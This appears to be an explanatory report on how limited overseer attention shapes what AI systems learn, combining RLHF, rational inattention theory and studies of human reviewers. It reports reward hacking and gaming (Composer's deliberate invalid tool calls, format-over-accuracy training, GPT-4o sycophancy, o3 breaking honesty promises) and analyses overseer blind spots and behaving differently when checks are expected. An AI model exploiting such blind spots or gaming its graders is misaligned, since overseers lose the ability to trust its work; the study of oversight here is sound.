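# How overseers with limited attention shape what AI systems learn to hide or emphasize

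## Overseers, their verdicts and how models learn from them

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges how an AI system behaves. For example, a person might pick the better of two answers, an engineer might allow or stop an AI agent's command, or a second AI system might score an essay against a list of criteria. Developers depend on these verdicts to train a system, approve what it does or correct it. No overseer can check everything a system does, so what will the system learn to do with the rest?

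Suppose an AI agent edits a program and submits the change with a short explanation. An engineer reviews the change and either approves it or sends it back. The engineer cares whether the code passes its automated tests (small programs that check that the code still works), whether the explanation is clear, and whether the code is secure against attackers. Each of these is an aspect of the work, meaning a feature that a reviewer can check separately from the others.

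The checks take very different amounts of effort. The test result appears as a green or red mark, and the engineer can tell whether the explanation is clear by reading it for a minute. Checking security takes more work, because a change with a vulnerability can pass every test and come with a clear explanation. To find the vulnerability, the engineer has to trace where the data comes from and who can reach it. How a sensible reviewer divides the time depends on how scarce attention is, which theorists of rational inattention write as λ.

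### Who oversees, and what a verdict does

The classic overseer is a paid rater. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists some interfaces where raters pick the better of two answers, some where they rank a whole group, and one where they score six or more outputs from 1 to 5 before ranking them all.

Users are overseers too, though they often don't think of themselves that way. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. That model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into reward and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

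AI judges do the same job where no simple test of correctness exists. They usually use a rubric, which breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model assesses the response on each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method has the drawback of depending strongly on the quality of the judge.

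Engineers can also oversee an agent by approving its actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% approval rate alone does not prove that users have stopped reading them. Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have sent these permission decisions to an automated classifier by default.

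Only some of these verdicts change the model. Raters' comparisons and judges' scores are collected for training, but a click on a permission prompt allows or blocks one command and may leave the model unchanged. Whether users' verdicts are used for training can depend on their subscription. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on the suggestions that individual Copilot users accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise customers are exempt.

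The distinction between training and gating is not sharp, however. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, where someone halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone watches behaviour in aggregate and may retrain the system. Developers also test a finished model before release, and if they dislike the results they go back and adjust the training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat this as a selection pressure in addition to reward. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes the test, the test works like a slow training signal.

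Both kinds of verdict failed together in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, standard evaluations looked good, none of the evaluations that governed deployment tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and began to roll it back within days.

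OpenAI later wrote of a "blind spot" in its evaluations. The term is useful for any aspect or class of cases that barely affects an overseer's verdict. The trial with users was a poor safeguard here because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that training had just pushed the model to improve.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train a model on people's verdicts. It relies on comparisons because people find it easier to compare answers than to write perfect ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, however, that each comparison reveals only part of what the person values. The procedure has four steps.

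1. The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. An overseer compares them and picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts. It gives every output a score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version.

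In production, developers usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so whatever the overseer overlooks can enter the training again in each round.

The link between verdicts and scores is a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in its usual form. For a prompt $x$ and two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $r$ as the reward model's score,

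$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the overseer prefers the first output, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero.

Suppose the coding agent submits two versions of a change that differ only in how clear the explanation is, and the engineer picks the clear one three times out of four. The reward model fits those verdicts best when it scores the clear version higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Now suppose the two versions differ only in security, which the engineer never checks. The engineer picks the secure version half the time, so the best-fitting difference in score is zero. In the fourth step, both versions earn the same reward, so that reward doesn't push the model toward either.

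Occasional checks help only a little. If the engineer checks security in one comparison out of ten, and always picks the secure version when checking, the secure version wins 55% of the time. The resulting reward gap is about 0.2, less than a fifth of the gap for clarity, even though a security flaw may matter far more to the engineer than a muddled paragraph.

Zero reward is not a penalty, of course. If secure code costs the model nothing, habits from earlier training can survive, and the penalty for drifting helps to preserve them. The trouble starts when security competes with something the engineer does see. Extra validation makes a change longer and harder to explain, or a stricter default breaks a test. Then the insecure version scores higher, and training favours it although nobody ever expressed a preference for insecure code. (It can go the other way as well: if careful code tends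 to come with the sort of explanation the engineer likes, security gains by association.)

The problem remains when an AI judge replaces the engineer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training with a rubric optimizes the model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, not to meet the goal the rubric approximates. A criterion missing from the rubric goes unchecked, just as security does when the engineer skips that check.

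### Three ways a model can change

The simplest change is that the model puts less effort into the aspect its overseer neglects. For example, the coding agent stops validating its inputs and concentrates on making the tests pass.

Composer is a real case of a model learning to make less effort. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, but an edit it never made could not. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often good, but this reward function never reversed the incentive to ask. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the team had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

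Composer also exploited a blind spot that hid whole examples from the reward, rather than one aspect of them. The developers had been discarding any example in which the model issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model started to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures were never penalized. Counting invalid calls as bad outcomes fixed the problem.

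A model can also change how it presents its work without changing the work itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained on problems that it cannot yet solve, with some reward for correct answers and some for putting the answer in the required format. The format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the model ends up producing confident, neatly boxed, wrong answers. The overseer did check correctness, but the format was easy to learn and the problems were too hard. A model can therefore learn polish instead of substance even under a fairly attentive overseer, and inattention makes this easier. The coding agent might similarly write a longer, more assured explanation, with a line about following good security practice that no one verifies.

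Hiding a feature here means making it less visible to the overseer, and emphasizing it means making it more visible. Neither word implies that the model does this intentionally.

The remaining possibility is that the model behaves differently when it expects a check. The coding agent might write secure code wherever it finds signs of a security review and careless code everywhere else. A correlation is enough to produce this behavior, without any intent to deceive. If the engineer checks security closely only in code that handles payments, then secure code gets extra reward only there, and the model can learn to be careful with payments without representing the engineer at all.

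None of these changes requires intent. Training strengthens whatever inside the model leads to rewarded behaviour, and reward depends on the behaviour, not the motive behind it. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. The highest reward could go to an agent that wants reward for its own sake, one that cooperates for now because it wants power later, or one with a collection of narrow habits that happen to produce the rewarded behaviour. When Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" its trick with the broken calls, they are reporting a change in behaviour that reinforcement alone would explain.

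### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. One party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. "Agent" here means whoever does the work, whereas in AI it means a system that acts with some autonomy. The coding agent is an agent in both senses. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that the principal benefits from the agent's effort but cannot observe it directly, so a rational agent cuts corners, which is known as moral hazard.

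Monitoring is the textbook remedy, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies it to systems built on language models. Drawing on the law of agency, Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that a principal can tighten control only so far before delegation stops being worthwhile. For example, an engineer who retraces every line of a change may save no effort by delegating it.

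So the engineer is a principal who sees the tests and the explanation but not the care that went into security. The analogy works to that extent, but it is wrong about where the agent's interests come from. An employee already has interests, such as money and free time, and the employer's problem is to steer them. According to *Aligned with Whom* (2022), the more basic question for AI is how to give the agent goals in the first place.

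Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a model so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, and that a model trained this way need not want reward. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing and picking up trash, but they don't automatically make the robot want the button pressed.

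An employee who learns that the boss never checks security can immediately stop bothering with it, but a model that habitually writes secure code will keep doing so until it happens to try something else during training and is rewarded for it. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning some cheats that would have been rewarded, because the models never happened to try them.

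Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more willing to treat the AI as a worker with a payoff. They call it plausible and useful to model an AI agent as maximizing its payment minus its costs, partly because the companies behind such agents do the same. Their evidence includes a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks, which its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to a middle level. But people at the company chose those settings, so the example seems to show a provider economizing and provides little evidence about whether a model shirks. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen grant that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear than a person's and depends on its training.

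More recent evidence partly supports the comparison with an employee. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

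Turner's point still holds, since Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can get high reward without representing reward at all. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that uses approval to get something else. But the experiment does show that a model's beliefs about its grader can influence its behavior, and that in this run their influence grew as training went on. The employee comparison fits such a model much better. It might stop working on security without any further training, just because it learned that nobody checks security any more.

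## Which aspects a rational overseer checks

An engineer who never checks security may be careless, or may be spending limited time sensibly. The theory of rational inattention describes the sensible case. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), traces the theory to a 2003 paper by the economist Christopher Sims. Herbert Simon had observed in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Sims turned this into a problem of choice, in which people with limited attention will make mistakes but can decide which ones to guard against.

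Earlier economic models usually gave people a narrow menu, such as paying a fixed fee to learn everything or paying nothing and learning nothing. In Sims's theory all the information is there for the taking, and people can learn any part of it as precisely as they like, but precision takes effort. That is roughly the position of an engineer who has the whole code change open on a screen. The engineer chooses what to learn so as to maximize

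$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \lambda\, I(\text{facts};\text{decision}),$$

where λ is the price of a unit of attention and $I$ is the mutual information between the facts about the work and the engineer's decision.

### How the theory measures attention

Mutual information is built from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If the possible facts have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, their entropy is

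$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If 5% of code changes are defective, whether a given change is defective has an entropy of only about 0.20 nats, because guessing "no" without looking will usually be right. An outcome that is already certain has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy about one thing when you learn another. If the engineer approves everything, an outsider who hears only the verdicts learns nothing about which changes are defective, so the mutual information is zero. It reaches the full 0.20 nats if the engineer approves exactly the sound changes, because the outsider then learns which changes are defective. For a blind spot, the mutual information is close to zero.

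We can measure the engineer's reading effort by the information in the decision if the engineer is an optimal overseer. Matějka and McKay prove in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that such an overseer's decision contains as much information as the overseer gained from reading, because an optimal overseer never spends effort learning something that leaves the decision unchanged. They also interpret this effort as asking yes-or-no questions. If the overseer picks the questions well and each takes the same effort, the expected total effort is proportional to the entropy removed.

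### Habit and payoff

Matějka and McKay's main result is a formula for the overseer's behavior. When the available actions have payoffs $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the probability of choosing action $i$ is

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}.$$

The term $P_i^0$ is how often the overseer chooses action $i$ across all cases, so it favors actions that are usually right. The exponential favors the action that is right in this particular case. When attention takes little effort, the exponentials differ enormously and the choice depends mostly on the facts of the case. If attention takes a lot of effort, they are all close to 1, and the overseer acts mostly out of habit, choosing each action about as often as it does overall.

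The overseer also chooses the habit, and the best habit depends on the payoffs, how much effort attention takes and how common each kind of case is. So an engineer who moves to a project with fewer defects should develop a different habit, and will then treat the same defective change differently.

### Approving or rejecting a change

Suppose the engineer gains 1 from approving a sound change, loses 10 from approving a defective one and gets 0 from rejecting any change. Each nat of attention reduces the engineer's payoff by 5. Let $q$ be the share of changes that are defective and $p$ the share of all changes that the engineer approves. The habit in the formula is $p$.

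The rule is easiest to use as odds. It multiplies the habitual odds of approval, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/5} \approx 1.22$ for a sound change and by $e^{-10/5} \approx 0.135$ for a defective one.

That leaves the habit. Matějka and McKay show that the best $p$ maximizes

$$(1-q)\ln\!\big(p\,e^{0.2}+1-p\big) + q\,\ln\!\big(p\,e^{-2}+1-p\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{1-q}{1-e^{-2}} - \frac{q}{e^{0.2}-1} \approx 1.157\,(1-q) - 4.517\,q,$$

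with $p$ held at 1 if the result is higher and at 0 if it is negative.

At a defect rate of 5%, $p$ is 0.873, so the habitual odds are about 6.9 to 1 in favor of approval. Multiplying by 0.135 gives odds of 0.93 to 1 for a defective change, so about 48% of defects pass. At a defect rate of 10%, $p$ is 0.589, the habitual odds are 1.43 to 1, and about 16% of defects pass.

| Defect rate | Sound changes approved | Defective changes approved | Defects approved per 1,000 changes |
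|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 5% | 89% | 48% | 24 |
| 10% | 64% | 16% | 16 |
| 15% | 35% | 6% | 8 |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The engineer misses a larger share of defects when defects are rarer. If an agent's defect rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of its defects that the engineer approves triples, and the number approved also rises. The engineer approves everything unread when the defect rate is below about 2.8% and rejects everything unread when it is above about 20.4%.

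The engineer examines a change until the chance of a defect either falls to 2.8%, which is low enough to approve, or climbs to 20.4%, which is high enough to reject. This is why 2.8% of the approved changes are defective in each of the table's 5%, 10% and 15% rows. If only 2% of changes are defective to begin with, the chance is already below the approval cutoff, so the engineer approves without opening the file.

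At a defect rate of 5%, the engineer's optimal policy lets half the defects through, and it is only slightly better than reading nothing. Approving every change unread yields an average payoff of 0.45 per change. Finding every defect would yield 0.95, but subtracting 0.99 for the attention required would leave the engineer slightly below zero. The optimal policy yields 0.61, minus 0.12 for attention, for a net payoff of 0.49.

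The calculation includes only the engineer's own losses. If a defect causes a loss of 10 for the engineer and 1,000 for the software's users, the engineer still checks as though the loss were 10. Maćkowiak and colleagues make the general point that attention can be worth more to society than to the person giving it.

The calculation also treats the defect rate as fixed, but an agent might change its behavior depending on how closely the engineer looks. People seem to be bad at reasoning about what the other side knows. In *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated* (Spurlino, 2026), pairs of players accepted or rejected deals that were good for one and bad for the other. Most players ignored how easily their opponent could learn which kind of deal it was. They did adjust when they faced a computer whose strategy they could see.

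At low defect rates, rejection drops out of the engineer's thinking altogether. Economists call the options that someone still entertains a consideration set. Caplin, Dean and Leahy worked out when an option falls outside it, in a result that Maćkowiak and colleagues summarize. Here the engineer never rejects as long as

$$(1-q)\,e^{-0.2} + q\,e^{2} \le 1,$$

which gives the same 2.8% cutoff. The idea matters more when there are many options. An engineer could also send a change to a security specialist, for example, but if that is rarely worthwhile, a rational engineer may never weigh it, even for the one change that needs it.

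### Dividing attention among aspects

Now suppose the engineer scores each aspect separately, as on a rubric. Before the engineer looks, their uncertainty about aspect $i$ follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The loss from a wrong score is the stake $w_i$ times the squared error. The aspects are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others.

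Checking reduces the variance from $\sigma_i^2$ to some smaller number $s_i$, which leaves an expected loss of $w_i s_i$. The entropy of a Gaussian is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so the check removes $\tfrac12\ln(\sigma_i^2/s_i)$ nats. The engineer therefore minimizes

$$w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2}{s_i}.$$

A closer check shrinks the first term and raises the second. The two balance at $s_i = \lambda/(2w_i)$. Since checking can't add uncertainty, the answer is

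$$s_i = \min\!\left(\sigma_i^2,\ \frac{\lambda}{2w_i}\right).$$

Maćkowiak and colleagues derive an equivalent rule for a manager who sets prices. The engineer ignores an aspect entirely when its stake times its variance is at most λ/2, which is 1 when λ is 2.

| Aspect | Stake | Variance before checking | Stake × variance | Variance after checking | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
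| Tests | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Security | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0% |

The engineer doesn't check security, even though it matters most, because they expect it to be nearly the same from one change to the next, so a check would probably turn up nothing new. They do read the explanation, which matters a tenth as much but varies a lot.

The last column also determines how much each score changes when the work improves. A one-point improvement in the tests raises the engineer's score for them by 0.75 on average, but a one-point improvement in security doesn't change the security score, so a reward model fitted to these scores learns nothing about security.

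Suppose an update then makes the agent less consistent, and the true variance of security rises to 0.2. Stake times variance is now 2, so it is worth checking security closely enough to bring the variance down to 0.1. But the engineer still believes the variance is 0.05 and doesn't check, so the expected loss from security quadruples from 0.5 to 2. An engineer who knew the true variance would spend about 0.69 on attention and cut the loss to 1.

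The theory doesn't require the overseer's beliefs to be right. Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that wrong beliefs can do extra damage under rational inattention, because they misdirect attention as well as judgment. In this example the wrong belief also persists, because the engineer's own reviews produce no evidence about security. Something else, such as an audit or a break-in, has to correct it.

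The assumption that an engineer scores each aspect separately is questionable, because approving or rejecting a change doesn't require it. Forming a single impression of the change's overall worth would take the least attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that a price-setter who could learn about any combination of the relevant conditions would learn only a weighted sum of them. Some models rule this out by assuming that each condition takes a separate act of attention. That seems closer to code review, where nobody can look up overall worth directly, and tracing how data flows through a program is a different task from reading the explanation.

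### Tests in the laboratory

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, tested the theory by showing students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asking them to choose an option whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. In one experiment, 46 students had to decide whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. They were right 62% of the time when a correct answer was worth $2 and 77% of the time when it was worth $30.

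Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of dividing attention among aspects. Each screen showed 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. In one version, telling 29 from 31 was worth $10 and telling 69 from 71 was worth $1. In another, the rewards were swapped. The 24 students were right 73% of the time on the $10 distinctions and 65% of the time on the $1 distinctions. They paid more attention to the distinctions with the larger reward, but a tenfold difference in reward raised accuracy by only eight percentage points.

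*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) used the same kind of screen and varied how common each case was. The 54 students had to say whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls. They knew the odds in advance, and a correct answer earned $10. When half the screens had 53 red balls, the students misjudged those screens 29% of the time. When only 15% of the screens had 53, they misjudged them 51% of the time. So they missed rarer cases more often, even though a miss cost just as much. Human reviewers outside the laboratory show a similar effect, though fatigue and other causes contribute to it.

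The same experiment gives weaker support for a sharp cutoff. Dean and Neligh used each student's accuracy when both cases were equally common to work out when that student should stop looking and always pick the likelier answer. Only about 30% of the students who should have stopped did so, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. An engineer facing a 2% defect rate would probably still look at some changes.

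A different experiment by Dean and Neligh rules out the simpler idea that people choose with random error. Students could take a safe payment or option B, which was slightly better in one case and worse in the other. The researchers then added option C, which paid a lot in the case where B was bad and nothing in the case where B was good. The share choosing B when it was the best option rose from 28% to 56%, although an extra option could only have taken choices away from B if attention were fixed. Option C had made it worthwhile to look at the screen, and students who looked sometimes discovered that B was the best option.

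Higher stakes may increase an overseer's total attention or only redistribute it. Sims's 2003 model had a fixed limit on information, so raising every stake at once would achieve nothing. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed three earlier experiments and found strong evidence against a fixed limit in tasks that involved comparing colors, recognizing shapes and counting balls. It found no such evidence when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because effort soon stops helping there. The paper also reports that a machine-learning system for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays failed the fixed-limit test when researchers varied the penalties used in training, while its choices remained consistent with costly learning. This result comes from only one system, but it suggests that the theory could apply to AI judges as well as to people.

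Field evidence supports this. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bartoš and coauthors sent fictitious applications to employers and landlords and recorded whether they opened the applicant's résumé or website. Employers, who reject most applicants, paid less attention to applicants whose names suggested a minority they viewed negatively. Landlords, who accept most applicants, paid more attention to those same applicants. Both groups paid more attention when what they learned might change their usual decision. An engineer who approves nearly everything should likewise read the work of agents with a bad reputation and approve the work of trusted agents with little checking.

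### Some facts are harder to see than others

The laboratory results support the general theory much better than they support the entropy formula. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 52 students had to tell 49 red balls from 51 for a chance at $40. As the reward for a correct answer rose from a 5% chance to a 95% chance, accuracy rose only from 67% to 75%. Under the entropy formula, the logarithm of the odds of being right should grow in proportion to the reward. A group that gets 67% right for a 5% chance should then get more than 99% right for a 40% chance, but the students got 71% right.

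Averaging over people who differ in how much effort attention takes them can exaggerate this kind of failure, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy across rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts, and in 8 it rose faster. If overseers are like these students, raising the penalty for a missed defect will increase checking by less than the worked examples suggest.

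The entropy formula also leaves out how hard a fact is to perceive. Under the formula, telling 49 red balls from 51 takes as much attention as telling 10 from 90, if the cases are equally likely and the payoffs are the same. Dean and Neligh asked 23 students whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. The students' accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball the count was further from 50, whereas the formula predicts no difference.

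This objection matters for oversight because a vulnerability is much harder to see than a failed test. The simplest fix is to let the difficulty of attention vary by aspect. If security has a difficulty of 10 per nat instead of 2, the engineer ignores it whenever stake times variance is at most 5. Even after its variance rises to 0.2, the product is only 2, so an engineer with perfectly accurate beliefs still won't check. In that case, correcting the belief isn't enough, and someone has to make the check easier or raise the stake.

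Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark best suited to settings where people can ask exactly the question they care about. If a student could ask someone knowledgeable which color was more common, 49 against 51 would be as easy to judge as 10 against 90. An engineer with a good security scanner is closer to that position than one with only the source code. Economists have developed other cost functions for settings where perception matters. The ones that best fit Dean and Neligh's data make neighboring cases harder to tell apart and allow accuracy to respond more slowly to rewards. The choice of cost function changes the exact cutoffs, but not the broad prediction that people attend more to what is important and uncertain.

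### Does anyone choose attention this way?

Nobody solves these equations before opening a file, and someone short of attention seems especially unlikely to. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people only need to behave as if they had solved them. A recruiter who reads hundreds of résumés a day, for example, learns which lines are worth reading. The researchers expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions like that and worst for sudden, unfamiliar ones, such as how to react when the car in front bursts a tire. The theory should therefore describe an engineer reviewing a hundredth routine change better than one dealing with an agent failure nobody has seen before.

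Studies of people who oversee AI only partly support the theory. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, much as the theory predicts. They also adjusted it to how interesting they found the task, which fits the theory only if boredom counts as part of the effort of paying attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who settled for checks that seemed good enough instead of looking for the best ones. A good-enough rule for checking can resemble the optimal one for years but fail to adjust when the agent changes.

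A deeper objection is that people often don't choose what they notice. Bright, surprising or prominent things are salient, meaning they capture attention. Dean, in *Rational Inattention in Economic Choice*, cites a study by Chetty and coauthors in which adding the sales tax to the posted price cut sales by about 8%, even though shoppers could report the tax rate accurately when asked. They already knew the rate, so the effort of learning it can't explain the drop. At most, when the tax wasn't posted, they were saving the effort of recalling it.

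People's avoidance of information is just as hard to reconcile with the theory. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge evidence that investors log in to their accounts less often after the market falls and more often when they expect a higher balance. An overseer who would rather not discover a problem might similarly check less often when they expect to find one.

Still, higher stakes can reduce even this sort of neglect. In an online shopping experiment that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, people underreacted less to a sales tax when it was three times the normal rate. The rival theories also overlap somewhat. In a model by Kőszegi and Szeidl, people give too much weight to the attributes on which their options differ most. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that rational inattention predicts something similar, because people attend to whatever they expect to vary.

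How to fix a blind spot depends on whether people overlook something because they don't expect it to vary or because it doesn't stand out when they look. If the engineer skips security because it has always been fine, figures on recent vulnerabilities should change that. If nothing on the screen draws the engineer's eye to it, a red warning beside the risky line may help much more than the figures. Salience also gives the agent's presentation more influence, since a confident sentence at the top of the explanation can draw attention away from the code even if the engineer has no reason to trust that sentence.

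## How fatigue, rarity and order affect human reviewers

A rational overseer checks less closely when defects are rare and more closely when they do more harm. The time of day and the order of files on a screen shouldn't matter in themselves. Researchers have tested this on people who check things for a living, such as radiologists, patent examiners and food inspectors. None of this work involved AI, which makes it a fairly clean test of how people allocate their attention.

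### Rare targets

Fewer than 1% of the images in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain what the reader is looking for (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). In North America, three or four of every thousand women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how rarity affects search by having people look for targets in simulated baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

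The theory predicts that when defects are rare, reviewers will favor the usual verdict more and search less, and both seem to happen. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets miss them more often and raise fewer false alarms. They decide faster that an image is clear, and eye tracking shows that they look at fewer objects before deciding. Part of the laboratory effect may come from habit, though, because someone who has pressed the "nothing here" key a hundred times in a row may press it again before thinking.

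Trained reviewers also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service. The radiologists there missed about 30% of the cancers, a figure also reported in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed about 12%. The main weakness of this comparison is that laboratory readers also know they are in a study, and nobody's treatment depends on their answers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners are also prone to missing rare targets and that drivers notice road hazards less when hazards are rare.

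Higher stakes alone could explain why radiologists find 70% of cancers at a rate of three or four in a thousand, while the engineer in the earlier approve-or-reject example stops reading when the defect rate falls to 2.8%. If the engineer's loss from a missed defect doubles from 10 to 20, the same formula puts the cutoff at about 0.3%.

Real people probably respond less sharply than that. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment that set rarity against reward. People found the rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but a target's frequency still affected the search more than its reward did.

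### Less time for each case

An employer can also ration attention directly. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office through a series of promotions. According to the paper, examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion cuts the time allowed, by roughly 10% to 15% according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*.

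After these promotions, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. The increase in grants makes sense because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is supposed to grant it. The theory also predicts this result, because under a tighter time limit, each hour spent searching for earlier inventions takes up a larger share of the time available for the whole application.

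Following the same examiners over time rules out lenient examiners being promoted more often as an explanation, but not the other effects of a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for experience, but a senior examiner may also have more authority or different motives. And a higher grant rate means more invalid patents only if examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer.

### Time on task

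People are usually less careful in the second hour of work than in the first, though the basic theory doesn't predict this. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth found that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. In Mackworth's laboratory version, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far.

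Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15% in half an hour.

A fall in detection can mean two different things. The watcher may have become worse at telling a signal from its absence, which is a loss of sensitivity, or may now want stronger evidence before reporting anything. The usual measure of sensitivity is

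$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose a watcher starts by catching 80% of signals and raising false alarms in 10% of the moments without one. An hour later the figures are 65% and 4%. Detection has dropped by 15 percentage points, but sensitivity has hardly moved, from 2.12 to 2.14. The watcher can still tell the difference and has just become more reluctant to speak up.

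In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis that looked only at sensitivity. They pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and compared the first period of each watch with the last, as *The vigilance decrement* describes. They wanted to find out which kinds of task reduce sensitivity, including whether it matters if people judge something physical, such as brightness, or symbolic, such as a digit.

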